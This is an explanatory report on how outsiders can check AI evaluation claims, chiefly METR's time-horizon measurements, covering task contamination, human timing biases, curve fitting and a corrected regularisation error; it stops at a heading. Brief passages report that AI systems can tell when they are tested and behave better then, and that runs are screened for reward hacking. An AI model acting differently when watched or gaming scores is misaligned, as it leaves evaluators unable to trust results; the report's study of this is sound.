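# Checking the Claims of AI Evaluation Organisations, and What They Must Disclose

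## What evaluation organisations claim and how outsiders can check it

An AI evaluation organisation is a body outside the AI developers that tests AI systems, or builds the tests, and publishes its findings. The main argument for outside testing is that developers also test their own models. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Laboratories, governments and journalists now rely on the outsiders' published findings. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists a METR test among the outside evaluations of its GPT-5 model.

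Six organisations come up often:

- METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, carry out long tasks on their own.
- Epoch AI collects data on AI models, such as the computing power that went into training them, and publishes benchmark results.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend.
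- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for serious risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce, does similar work for the US government.
- ARC Prize is a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

### Kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a score, which is the share of a task suite (a set of test problems) that a model completes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that recent models completed about half of the paper's tasks. Anyone checking a score needs the tasks, the marking rules and the model's attempts.

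A trend claim combines results from many models over several years. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Such a claim also depends on which models the researchers include and whether they tested the older ones in a comparable way.

Comparisons between AI and human performance depend on which humans are used. METR puts GPT-5's "50% time horizon", which is measured in human working time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. But when Kwa and colleagues tested people on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer less than half an hour.

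Claims about what a model tends to do are harder to establish than claims about what it can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested, and that they behave better then. If that is right, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but says it is unclear whether they are feasible.

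An incident account reports a particular event. In a minor example, METR's public update log records that on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its measurements. Regularisation is a setting that restrains the curve METR fits to the data. Outsiders can examine that event with public data and code. When an AI agent does something on a developer's own systems, the developer usually holds the logs, and nobody else can check the account without access to them.

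### What the 50% time horizon means

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. If an agent nearly always completes tasks that take people five minutes and almost never completes tasks that take them a day, its 50% time horizon is somewhere between the two.

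The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. METR researcher David Rein gave examples in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An easy task is to pick, from a few file names, the file most likely to hold a password. A medium one, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, is to write a short script that processes a table of data. One of the hardest, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours, is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent its inputs) have been scrambled.

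*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts current results, warns against several misreadings of a time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not cover all two-hour intellectual work. The human times are for someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Succeeding "half the time" does not mean having a 50% chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

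Rein said METR concentrates on software because the risks that most concern it depend on software skills, developers put much of their effort there, and a computer can mark the answers. He accepted the objection that this focus leads people to overestimate what AI can do elsewhere, calling it "basically a legitimate concern".

### From raw attempts to a White House report

A time-horizon result passes through many hands before it reaches a policymaker, and it loses something at most of them.

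METR first connects the model to a harness (the prompts, tools and control software through which the model works) and adjusts the harness on a small practice set. It then does six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. Each run leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record more detailed than anything published later. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut that does not show the ability being tested, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

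Scoring turns each transcript into a success or a failure, so a near miss counts the same as an attempt that the model abandoned early. Kwa and colleagues based the pass mark for graded tasks on human performance. They averaged human times over successful attempts only, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Rein said that a failure by a competent person is also evidence that a task is hard, but that METR would need more people per task to make good use of it. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and estimated those durations themselves.

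Next, a fitted curve reduces each model's results to a single number, its horizon, so a reader can no longer see which tasks the model failed or why. A line through those numbers gives the trend. The uncertainty should still be reported. The paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It treats the slope as more reliable than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

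The paper also reports much of what the single number leaves out. Horizons are four to six times shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. Models also do worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the complications of real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. That is a fair answer to doubts about the speed of progress, but it does not address the critic's point that success rates on messy tasks were low.

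METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced a paper first released under the same title, mentions the possibility of "substantial model error" and leaves the fuller discussion of limitations to the paper. The post predicts agents that can complete a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks "in under five years". Ben West (2025), one of the paper's lead authors, posted the same summary on a forum with "in under a decade" instead. The paper also uses the longer period, but for a prediction that holds even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten. The forum post's opening summary omits that condition. The word "Software" was later added to the paper's title, and the NeurIPS version includes it.

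Social media posts largely left out the restriction to software. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that the paper makes no claim about tasks in general, but complained that none of the posts he had seen about it considered that a result about software might not extend to the rest of cognition. Specialists can change the meaning too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, describes a model's result as the "longest task that the model can complete", although the same page also describes the fitted curve. A model can complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and fail some much shorter ones.

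Press coverage has sometimes restored the missing caveats. Derek Thompson, a journalist who set out to correct misunderstandings of the chart, quoted a METR employee who had told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR recommended the MIT Technology Review article as particularly nuanced.

The result reached policymakers by more than one route. METR described the research as forthcoming in its comment on the US AI Action Plan, when readers could not yet check it. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, then wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete had been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years". That sentence does not include "software" or "50%", though the title of the accompanying chart includes both. The Council kept METR's caution that agents could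 not yet carry out substantive projects on their own. Its source was the March 2025 blog post, which was ten months old by then. In the meantime, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had called the restriction to software and research tasks an important limitation and noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

### Four ways to check a claim

*Reproduction* means running the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. *Reanalysis* means analysing the original data with other defensible choices, such as fitting a different curve, to see whether the conclusion holds. *Replication* means collecting new data by rerunning the tests or building new ones. In an *audit*, an outsider inspects the evidence behind a claim, including evidence that is not public.

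Terms for these checks vary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "replication testing" only for re-running existing evaluations. Its "methodology review" (whether the test measures what it should) and "holistic review" (whether the conclusion follows from the evidence) are both kinds of audit.

| Check | Data and code | Model access and money | Confidentiality agreement | Errors a checker can find | Errors a checker is likely to miss |
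|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original results, human times and analysis code | No model access; little money | None if the files are public | Published numbers that do not match the data; missing files; undocumented steps | Bad tasks, wrongly scored attempts, a poor choice of method |
| Reanalysis | Results for each task and model; the checker's own code | No model access; skilled time | None if the files are public | Conclusions that hang on one curve, weighting or selection of models | Faults in the data themselves |
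| Replication | Tasks, harness and marking rules, or new tasks of the same kind | Access to the same model version; possibly weeks of work, and paid people if new tasks need timing | Needed for private tasks and unreleased models | Results that depend on chance, on small changes of prompt, or on one set of tasks | Runs that the first team left out; faults in any tasks that the checker reuses |
| Audit | Transcripts, internal records and unpublished results | Model access only if the auditor also runs tests; expert time | Usually needed | Selective reporting, wrongly scored attempts, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Faults that show only when someone runs the test; events that nobody recorded |

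A successful reproduction gives only limited reassurance, as METR's regularisation mistake shows. Anyone who reran the analysis with the same faulty setting would have got the same faulty numbers. A reanalyst would have varied the setting, and so would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that replicating a test often reveals errors in how the first team implemented it, or a surprising sensitivity to minor changes in the prompt. Reviewers who work only from documents cannot catch such errors, because documents describe the test as its designers intended it.

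Anyone with the skills can recompute METR's time horizon numbers, including the formula behind the curve, because METR has released its raw data and analysis code. In a 2025 blog post, METR also invited others to replicate and extend the work. Rerunning the tests is a separate job, and it presents most of the obstacles.

### Why AI evaluations are hard to check

Organisations keep some tasks private to prevent contamination, which is when a model's score is inflated because the problems or their answers were in its training data. METR will run its private tasks only through providers that retain no data. Keeping tasks private is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot see whether a task is broken or marked unfairly.

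Outsiders also cannot rerun an evaluation on a model that its developer has withdrawn. OpenAI had removed the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from its API by the time Kwa and colleagues ran their tests. They used the closest available models instead, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. Nobody can now test directly whether this substitution affected the early part of the trend. Models that are still available do not always give the same answer, so even a faithful rerun will differ somewhat from the original.

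Time-horizon evaluations also take so much work that few critics could repeat them. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each one, often with restarts when the infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. The human testing takes longer. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, well over a working year for one person.

The claims that matter most for a release decision often concern models the public cannot yet use. OpenAI has outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on OpenAI's o1 model both appeared after such a review. Once a model is public, others can test it, but not always in the same version, because assessors may have worked with an early one or one with fewer safeguards.

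Published results are also incomplete, and some lie beyond what the test can reliably measure. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. That month it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so reproducing a 20-hour figure exactly would not make it more trustworthy.

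The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for these evaluations and that assessors design their studies differently, so comparing one organisation's result with another's is a poor substitute for checking it directly. Outsiders who test a model without an invitation may run a legal risk. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protections for third-party evaluators.

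## Tracing where the data came from

An outsider checking an evaluation claim should first find out who made the data, how they made it, and what has changed since. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step, and reproducing the analysis does not reveal them.

The American Economic Association has a data editor, whose team checks the data and code behind papers before its journals publish them. Authors must explain where each dataset came from and how another researcher could obtain it, even if the data is confidential. AI evaluators could follow the same rule without revealing their private tasks, because a public entry for a private task can still list its author, its date and the source of its human time.

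| What to ask for | What it lets a reader detect |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each task, when, and whether the task or a solution is public | Contamination; authors with a stake in the result |
| Who the human participants were, and how the organisation recruited and paid them | A comparison group that is faster or slower than the people the claim is about; pay that rewards slow work or giving up |
| Which attempts the organisation excluded, and why | Averages that look better or worse because failures are missing |
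| Which values it measured and which it estimated | Results that depend on someone's judgement, especially for the longest tasks |
| Model version, harness version, grader and dates | Differences between models that come from the software or the marking |
| Every later change to tasks, data and code | Trends that mix incompatible measurements; quotations from superseded versions |

METR has published enough about its time horizons for an outsider to fill in much of this record. The most detailed complaints about the data are in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, and the record supports some of them better than others.

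### Who wrote the tasks, and what is public

The original suite combined three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each, and SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) 66 single steps that take 30 seconds or less. That makes 170 tasks, but Kwa and colleagues also give the total as 169, probably because they count RE-Bench as seven tasks in one place and six in another.

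METR created RE-Bench and SWAA in-house, and outside contractors wrote some of the HCAST tasks. One contractor described the process in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. In the comments on that post, a METR author mentioned that Claude, one of the model families tested, had written many of the SWAA tasks. This could have favoured Claude, but it probably made little difference to the results. GPT-4 and the later models with recorded scores all got at least 97% on those tasks, which are mainly used to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3.

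HCAST labels each task by how much of it is public. The labels separate tasks that only METR has seen, tasks with the problem online but not the solution, tasks with both online, and tasks with an online solution that looks easy for a model to memorise. Witkin, citing the HCAST paper, reports that 64 tasks, or 34% of the full collection, have public solutions. The time-horizon suite used only part of that collection, so he looked up the task families (groups of similar tasks) that METR had included. He could identify 35 of the 46 families. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems, so 21 of the 35 (60%) had some risk of contamination.

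Families vary in size, but counting tasks gives a similar answer. In the same discussion under the contributor's post, a METR author said 32 of the HCAST tasks in the paper were fully private. That leaves 65 of 97, or about two-thirds, with some public element. The public record therefore supports Witkin on how exposed the tasks were, but it does not establish his further claim that the solutions were "almost certainly" in the models' training data.

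The published count of public tasks is much lower for version 1.1 of the suite, which METR released in January 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 34 of the 228 tasks as public, about 15%. They are 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, all five remaining RE-Bench tasks and one of the 66 SWAA tasks. This count seems to cover only tasks that METR has listed publicly, each with a request not to train on it, while the HCAST labels also cover puzzles and solutions that exist elsewhere online. Applying the HCAST labels to all 228 tasks would show how many are still exposed in that wider sense.

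The contributor's own task is labelled "fully private", but he points out that METR could not have known if he had reused the idea elsewhere or shared a solution. The date of a task is more reliable evidence. He wrote his in April 2024, so no model trained before then can have seen it.

A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing any task. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 were, and that each task's topic was public. Training a model on those topics could raise its horizon, sometimes unintentionally.

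Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that RE-Bench contains. That is plausible, but an outsider would need Anthropic's training records to confirm Anthropic's answer.

### Who supplied the human times

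Kwa and colleagues describe the people they timed as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR staff did the SWAA tasks themselves because METR's usual setup adds several seconds of overhead, which is too much when a task takes two seconds.

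Witkin took several further details from the HCAST paper. The table compares his figures with the time-horizon paper.

| Witkin's figure | What Kwa and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| 286 successful attempts used | The same number |
| 563 attempts in total (from the HCAST paper) | 558 in the main text, for HCAST and RE-Bench together; about 460 in an appendix, for the HCAST tasks |
| 140 participants, with about four tasks each (from the HCAST paper) | No number of participants |
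| Recruitment mainly through METR employees' professional network (from the HCAST paper) | Participants' qualifications, but not how METR found them |
| $50–$100 an hour, plus $25–$150 an hour in bonuses (from the HCAST paper) | Bonuses for success and speed, but no rates |
| METR's own maintainers 5 to 18 times faster | The same range, from four software issues |

The time-horizon paper agrees with Witkin on every point they both cover except the number of attempts. Anyone checking the head count, recruitment or pay rates needs the HCAST paper.

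Witkin argues that about three people per task, all from one social network, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. His estimate of three is slightly low. The 21 tasks with estimated times had no usable attempts, so the 286 successes cover about 80 tasks, or between three and four each, which is still very few.

METR answers that it never meant to measure people in general. David Rein told AXRP that METR wanted people with reasonable expertise who would naturally do such work. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors added that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. This explains why METR chose professionals, but it does not show that METR's contacts are typical professionals. Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, recruiting through METR's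 network may have made the human times too short, the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

Witkin treats the speed of METR's maintainers as proof that the human times are inflated. But the "5 to 18 times" figure rests on only four issues in METR's own code, the only ones for which METR had times from both maintainers and contractors. On three of them, the maintainer needed five minutes and the contractor more than an hour, though one of those contractors worked on a slightly different version of the problem. On the fourth, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes before METR could use it. The maintainers also knew the code already, whereas METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little background. The ratios therefore cannot simply be applied to the main suite.

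METR agrees with Witkin about the direction of the error, and warns on its results page that its times are probably too long because the participants lacked context. Kwa and colleagues saw the effect when they watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. The public record therefore shows that missing context lengthened METR's human times, but nobody has measured by how much on tasks that take several hours.

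A separate objection is that participants were paid by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer. According to Witkin, everyone who succeeded also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time participants spent on the task. The fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. Witkin argues that anyone unlikely to be the fastest could still earn more by working slowly.

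That depends on whether more work was available. On a task that averages four hours, a participant on $100 an hour who does not expect to win the speed bonus would earn $500 by finishing in three hours ($167 an hour) and $700 by finishing in five ($140 an hour). Working slowly therefore pays better only if no other task is waiting. Kwa and colleagues describe a situation in which other tasks were available, and write that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Witkin is right that the incentives could have distorted the times, but the published figures do not show in which direction.

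### Which attempts METR left out

Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful attempts, partly because using the failures would have required many more attempts, and partly because many people had failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as an interruption, boredom or lack of the right expertise.

Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. The HCAST contributor gives a hypothetical example in which one task takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another takes from 1 to 100. If METR stops most attempts at about eight hours, the successful attempts at the two tasks will have about the same average length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

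This bias is in the opposite direction to the one Witkin describes, because missing context makes the human times too long while missing failures make them too short. Nobody has measured whether the two biases roughly cancel out.

The treatment of failures matters a great deal. As an experiment, Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon for their human participants in the same way as for an AI model. The result was about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons connected with the pay scheme.

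An outsider cannot tell from the paper exactly how many attempts failed. The main text implies that 51% succeeded (286 of 558), while the appendix implies 62% (286 of about 460). The two totals may cover different sets of tasks, since the main text includes RE-Bench, but then the number of successes should also differ. A list of all the attempts, with the reason for each exclusion, would resolve the discrepancy.

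METR combines the times from successful attempts using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to unusually long times than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the models' success better. According to the January 2026 METR post, an ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25%. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and METR disclosed the choice.

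### Which times METR measured and which it estimated

The share of tasks with estimated rather than measured times has grown with the suite. In the original version, METR had no measured time for 21 tasks, or 12%. In version 1.1, it uses an expert's estimate for 29%, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent study by two statisticians at UC Berkeley.

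Estimates matter most for the longest tasks. METR's announcement of version 1.1 reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 have measured human times, one fewer than in the original suite. The longest tasks distinguish the newest models from one another, so the latest horizons depend heavily on estimates.

METR's researchers based the estimates on similar tasks and on trial runs outside the formal timing conditions. The HCAST contributor describes one such case, in which no timed participant completed his task and METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester he had recruited himself. Both of them earned more if the reported time was longer. He says that he reported honestly and trusts that the tester did too, but he dislikes the incentive. METR's data also put the easy version of his task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

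When he repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the forecast barely changed. He thought this might be because most of those tasks were so hard that no AI had completed them. The result is less reassuring now, because by March 2026 METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and a horizon that long depends heavily on the longest tasks.

Witkin notes that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. METR acknowledged this in March 2026 and estimated how large the errors might be. It found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four. On the same assumptions, the average of four attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases.

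These figures cover only random error. METR treated the average of its participants' times as the true time, so a bias that all participants shared would not show up. METR could test its estimates only on tasks that someone had completed under timed conditions. The estimates may be worse for tasks that people tried and failed to complete.

METR's researchers have disagreed about whether the times for the longest tasks are too short or too long. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected them to be too short, because failures were missing from the data. The March 2026 post argues that most are probably too long, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Timing more people on those tasks would help to show which effect is larger.

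### Which models, harnesses and graders METR used

Kwa and colleagues at METR ran most models in a simple harness, in which the model proposes a command and the software carries it out. Because o1 struggled with tools, they gave it a more elaborate harness, in which the model proposes six commands and scores each twice, and the software runs the one with the highest average score. They spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting the setup for o1 and another two to three for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did little for the other models. Part of the difference between two models' results may therefore reflect how much work METR put into each model's setup.

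The paper's list of harnesses omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the strongest model in the study. The text implies that both used the simple harness, but a full record would state this explicitly. GPT-2 never attempted the longer tasks because it could not handle enough text at once. METR entered zeros for it on those tasks, reasoning that the stronger GPT-3 had scored zero. The assumption is reasonable, and because the paper discloses it, readers can remove the zeros and see what changes.

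For version 1.1, METR switched from its own Vivaria platform to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To check whether the switch affected results, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences are within METR's wide confidence intervals, but a reader who did not know about the switch might attribute them to the models.

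METR uses code to mark all the tasks in its suite, so the record should identify the version of that code. Where people do the marking, the record should identify them. When METR had people grade solutions to its own software issues, the maintainers' scores correlated closely with one another (88–91%), while the contractors' scores correlated much less closely (50–60%).

### What METR has changed since

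Between the two versions of the suite, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also changed 53 of the 155 it kept, revising the human times for 26 of them. METR says the removed and altered tasks generally had confusing descriptions, errors in the marking code or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. The repairs improve the suite, but they also show that the original results depended partly on faulty tasks.

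Some models' horizons moved by more than half as a result. METR says it did not choose tasks by a rigid rule and that the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty. A trend that combines both versions therefore mixes two slightly different measurements. METR does this itself for models released before 2023, which it did not retest, and labels the result a hybrid.

METR's public data cover both versions, so an outsider can compare them task by task. The dated log on its results page records the regularisation fix of March 2026 but has no entry for the new task suite, which the page mentions elsewhere.

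The paper has changed too. In the earlier version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that growth since 2023 matched the long-run rate to within 11%. In the current version, growth since 2023 is about 20% faster than the long-run rate. Someone who checks a journalist's quotation against the wrong version could wrongly accuse the journalist of an error.

A record of sources also shows when two sources use the same data. Epoch AI republishes METR's time horizons, so a match between their figures is not independent evidence that the figures are correct.

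### Whether the trend survives errors in the human times

METR's main defence is that the trend can be right even if the individual horizons are wrong. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the doubling time does not change. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be so uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's participants did, but nobody can do a five-second task much faster. Correcting for that would lower recent models' horizons more than those of early models, so the trend would be slower.

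The January 2026 METR post answers that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports this for the long run. The time horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If o3's horizon were five times too high and GPT-2's were correct, there would still be more than nine doublings, and the doubling time would rise from about seven months to about eight and a half.

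The same error matters far more over a shorter period. In version 1.1, horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 6.5 doublings. If the last figure were five times too high, there would be only about four doublings, and the doubling time would be more than 50% longer. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in the estimates could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

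Even an error large enough to undermine the estimate of recent acceleration would leave rapid growth since 2019 on METR's tasks. Witkin therefore overstated his case when he claimed, in a comment on his article, that the graph should change the beliefs only of someone who doubted that AI was getting better at software engineering. A METR author gave a view closer to what the data support in a reply to the HCAST contributor, saying that the team is most confident that there is some exponential trend on its tasks and least confident that the results extend to real software work.

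Further analysis of the existing data cannot show how large the shared errors are, because nearly all the measured times for tasks over a minute come from the same pool of people under a similar pay scheme. Someone would have to recruit engineers from outside METR's network, pay them differently and time them on the same tasks. The 26 longest tasks without measured times would be the most useful place to start. A Transformer reader suggested that Witkin write down what he expects such a test to find, and Witkin said he would consider it. Cost is a serious obstacle, as METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people for the original suite. One METR author expected the organisation to adopt a different approach to judging safety before it had measured times for every task.

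## Recomputing and reanalysing the published numbers

Once the origin of the data is clear, a checker can redo the calculation. For METR's time horizons this takes no access to any AI model:

1. Download the data and the analysis code, and note the version and date of both.
2. Reproduce the headline number before changing anything.
3. List the choices behind it, such as the type of curve, the weighting of tasks and the tasks included. Anyone who writes this list after seeing new results may be tempted to keep only the choices that support a favoured answer.
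4. Change one choice at a time and leave the rest as published.
5. Report the full range of results, including those that hardly differ from the original.

### What METR has released

METR's results page links to its raw data and analysis code. The data include the outcome of each run and show whether METR measured or estimated each task's length. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, a statistician who works with METR explained where to find the measured-or-estimated label in the data.

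A thorough search of the files can turn up data that earlier reanalyses missed. The LessWrong reanalyst believed that METR had released only an average human time for each task, and so treated those averages as exact. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later found run-level data in the same repository and used it to model the errors in the human times.

Outsiders cannot check every part of the calculation. They can count the successes, but they need the transcript to check whether METR scored a run correctly. Nobody can recompute an estimated task length, because it came from someone's judgement. New results may also appear on the website before they reach the public files. Readers of *How to game the METR plot* had to ask METR for an update.

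A checker also needs to use the published number that matches the version of the code. METR's January 2026 figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction it made to its code in March, so the current code should give a lower figure. For a recent model, a mismatch of up to 20% may only mean that the checker has compared an old number with the output of new code, or the reverse.

### The curve behind the time horizon

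METR summarises each AI model's results with a curve that relates success to task length. Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from psychometric testing of people. If t is the time a task takes people, the predicted chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve has two unknowns for each AI model. One is h, the 50% time horizon, which is the value of t at which p is one half. The other is β, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are (t/h)^β. Each doubling of task length doubles those odds if β is 1, but multiplies them by about 1.5 if β is 0.6. METR writes the same formula as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length.

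The code looks for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It fits each AI model separately, so one model's results don't affect another's horizon.

METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without this weighting, a few large families would have more influence, but METR reported in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that removing it changes horizons by less than 10%.

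The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives 1 + (t/h)^β = 1.25, so (t/h)^β = 1/4 and:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is h = 719 minutes, or 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon would be about 71 minutes with an illustrative slope of 0.6, or about 127 minutes with a slope of 0.8. The percentages in METR's March note imply an actual 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and so a slope close to 0.6.

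The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. If an AI model solves a few more very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at anything. METR (2026) acknowledged this in its January post on the limitations of time horizons and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR had not used one because the 80% figure began as an afterthought, the suite had too few tasks, and the full analysis already required about 300,000 fits.

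### What the confidence intervals cover

Most of those fits are used to compute the confidence intervals. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different tasks. The code draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

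The intervals are wide. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January post says its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Version 1.1 added long tasks, and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR resamples the tasks separately for each AI model, but an easy set of tasks would raise both models' horizons together, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally capable. A comparison of two models should use the same tasks for both in every round of resampling and take the ratio of their horizons, which the public data make possible. Even then, the January post warns against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

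### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code added a regularisation penalty to the curve-fitting method described above. It multiplied the measure of fit by a constant, C, which METR had set to 10, and then subtracted β². The penalty is meant to stop a curve from following noise too closely, but it favoured small values of β, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

A flat curve distorts the horizon estimate most where there are few tasks to constrain it. Suppose the data show clearly that an AI model completes 80% of tasks lasting 127 minutes, but the suite has too few long tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A slope of 0.8 then implies a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while a slope of 0.6 implies about 21 hours. The penalty therefore overstated the 50% horizons of strong models. It tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models, which fail most of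 the suite, and it lowered 80% horizons for nearly all models.

METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the long-run rate.

Kwa and colleagues had included a check on regularisation in the paper. They tried strengths between 0.01 and 0.2 and concluded that the trend was not sensitive to them. If their measure of strength is the inverse of C, as is usual, the faulty setting corresponds to 0.1, well inside that range. Their conclusion was reasonable, because the penalty made little difference to a trend over six years. But they were testing the forecast date of a one-month horizon, and a setting can distort the newest model's result while barely changing that date.

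Neither METR's update log nor its March note identifies who noticed the mistake, so the public record does not show whether an outsider found it in the released code or METR found it internally.

### How far the result for Claude Opus 4.6 moves

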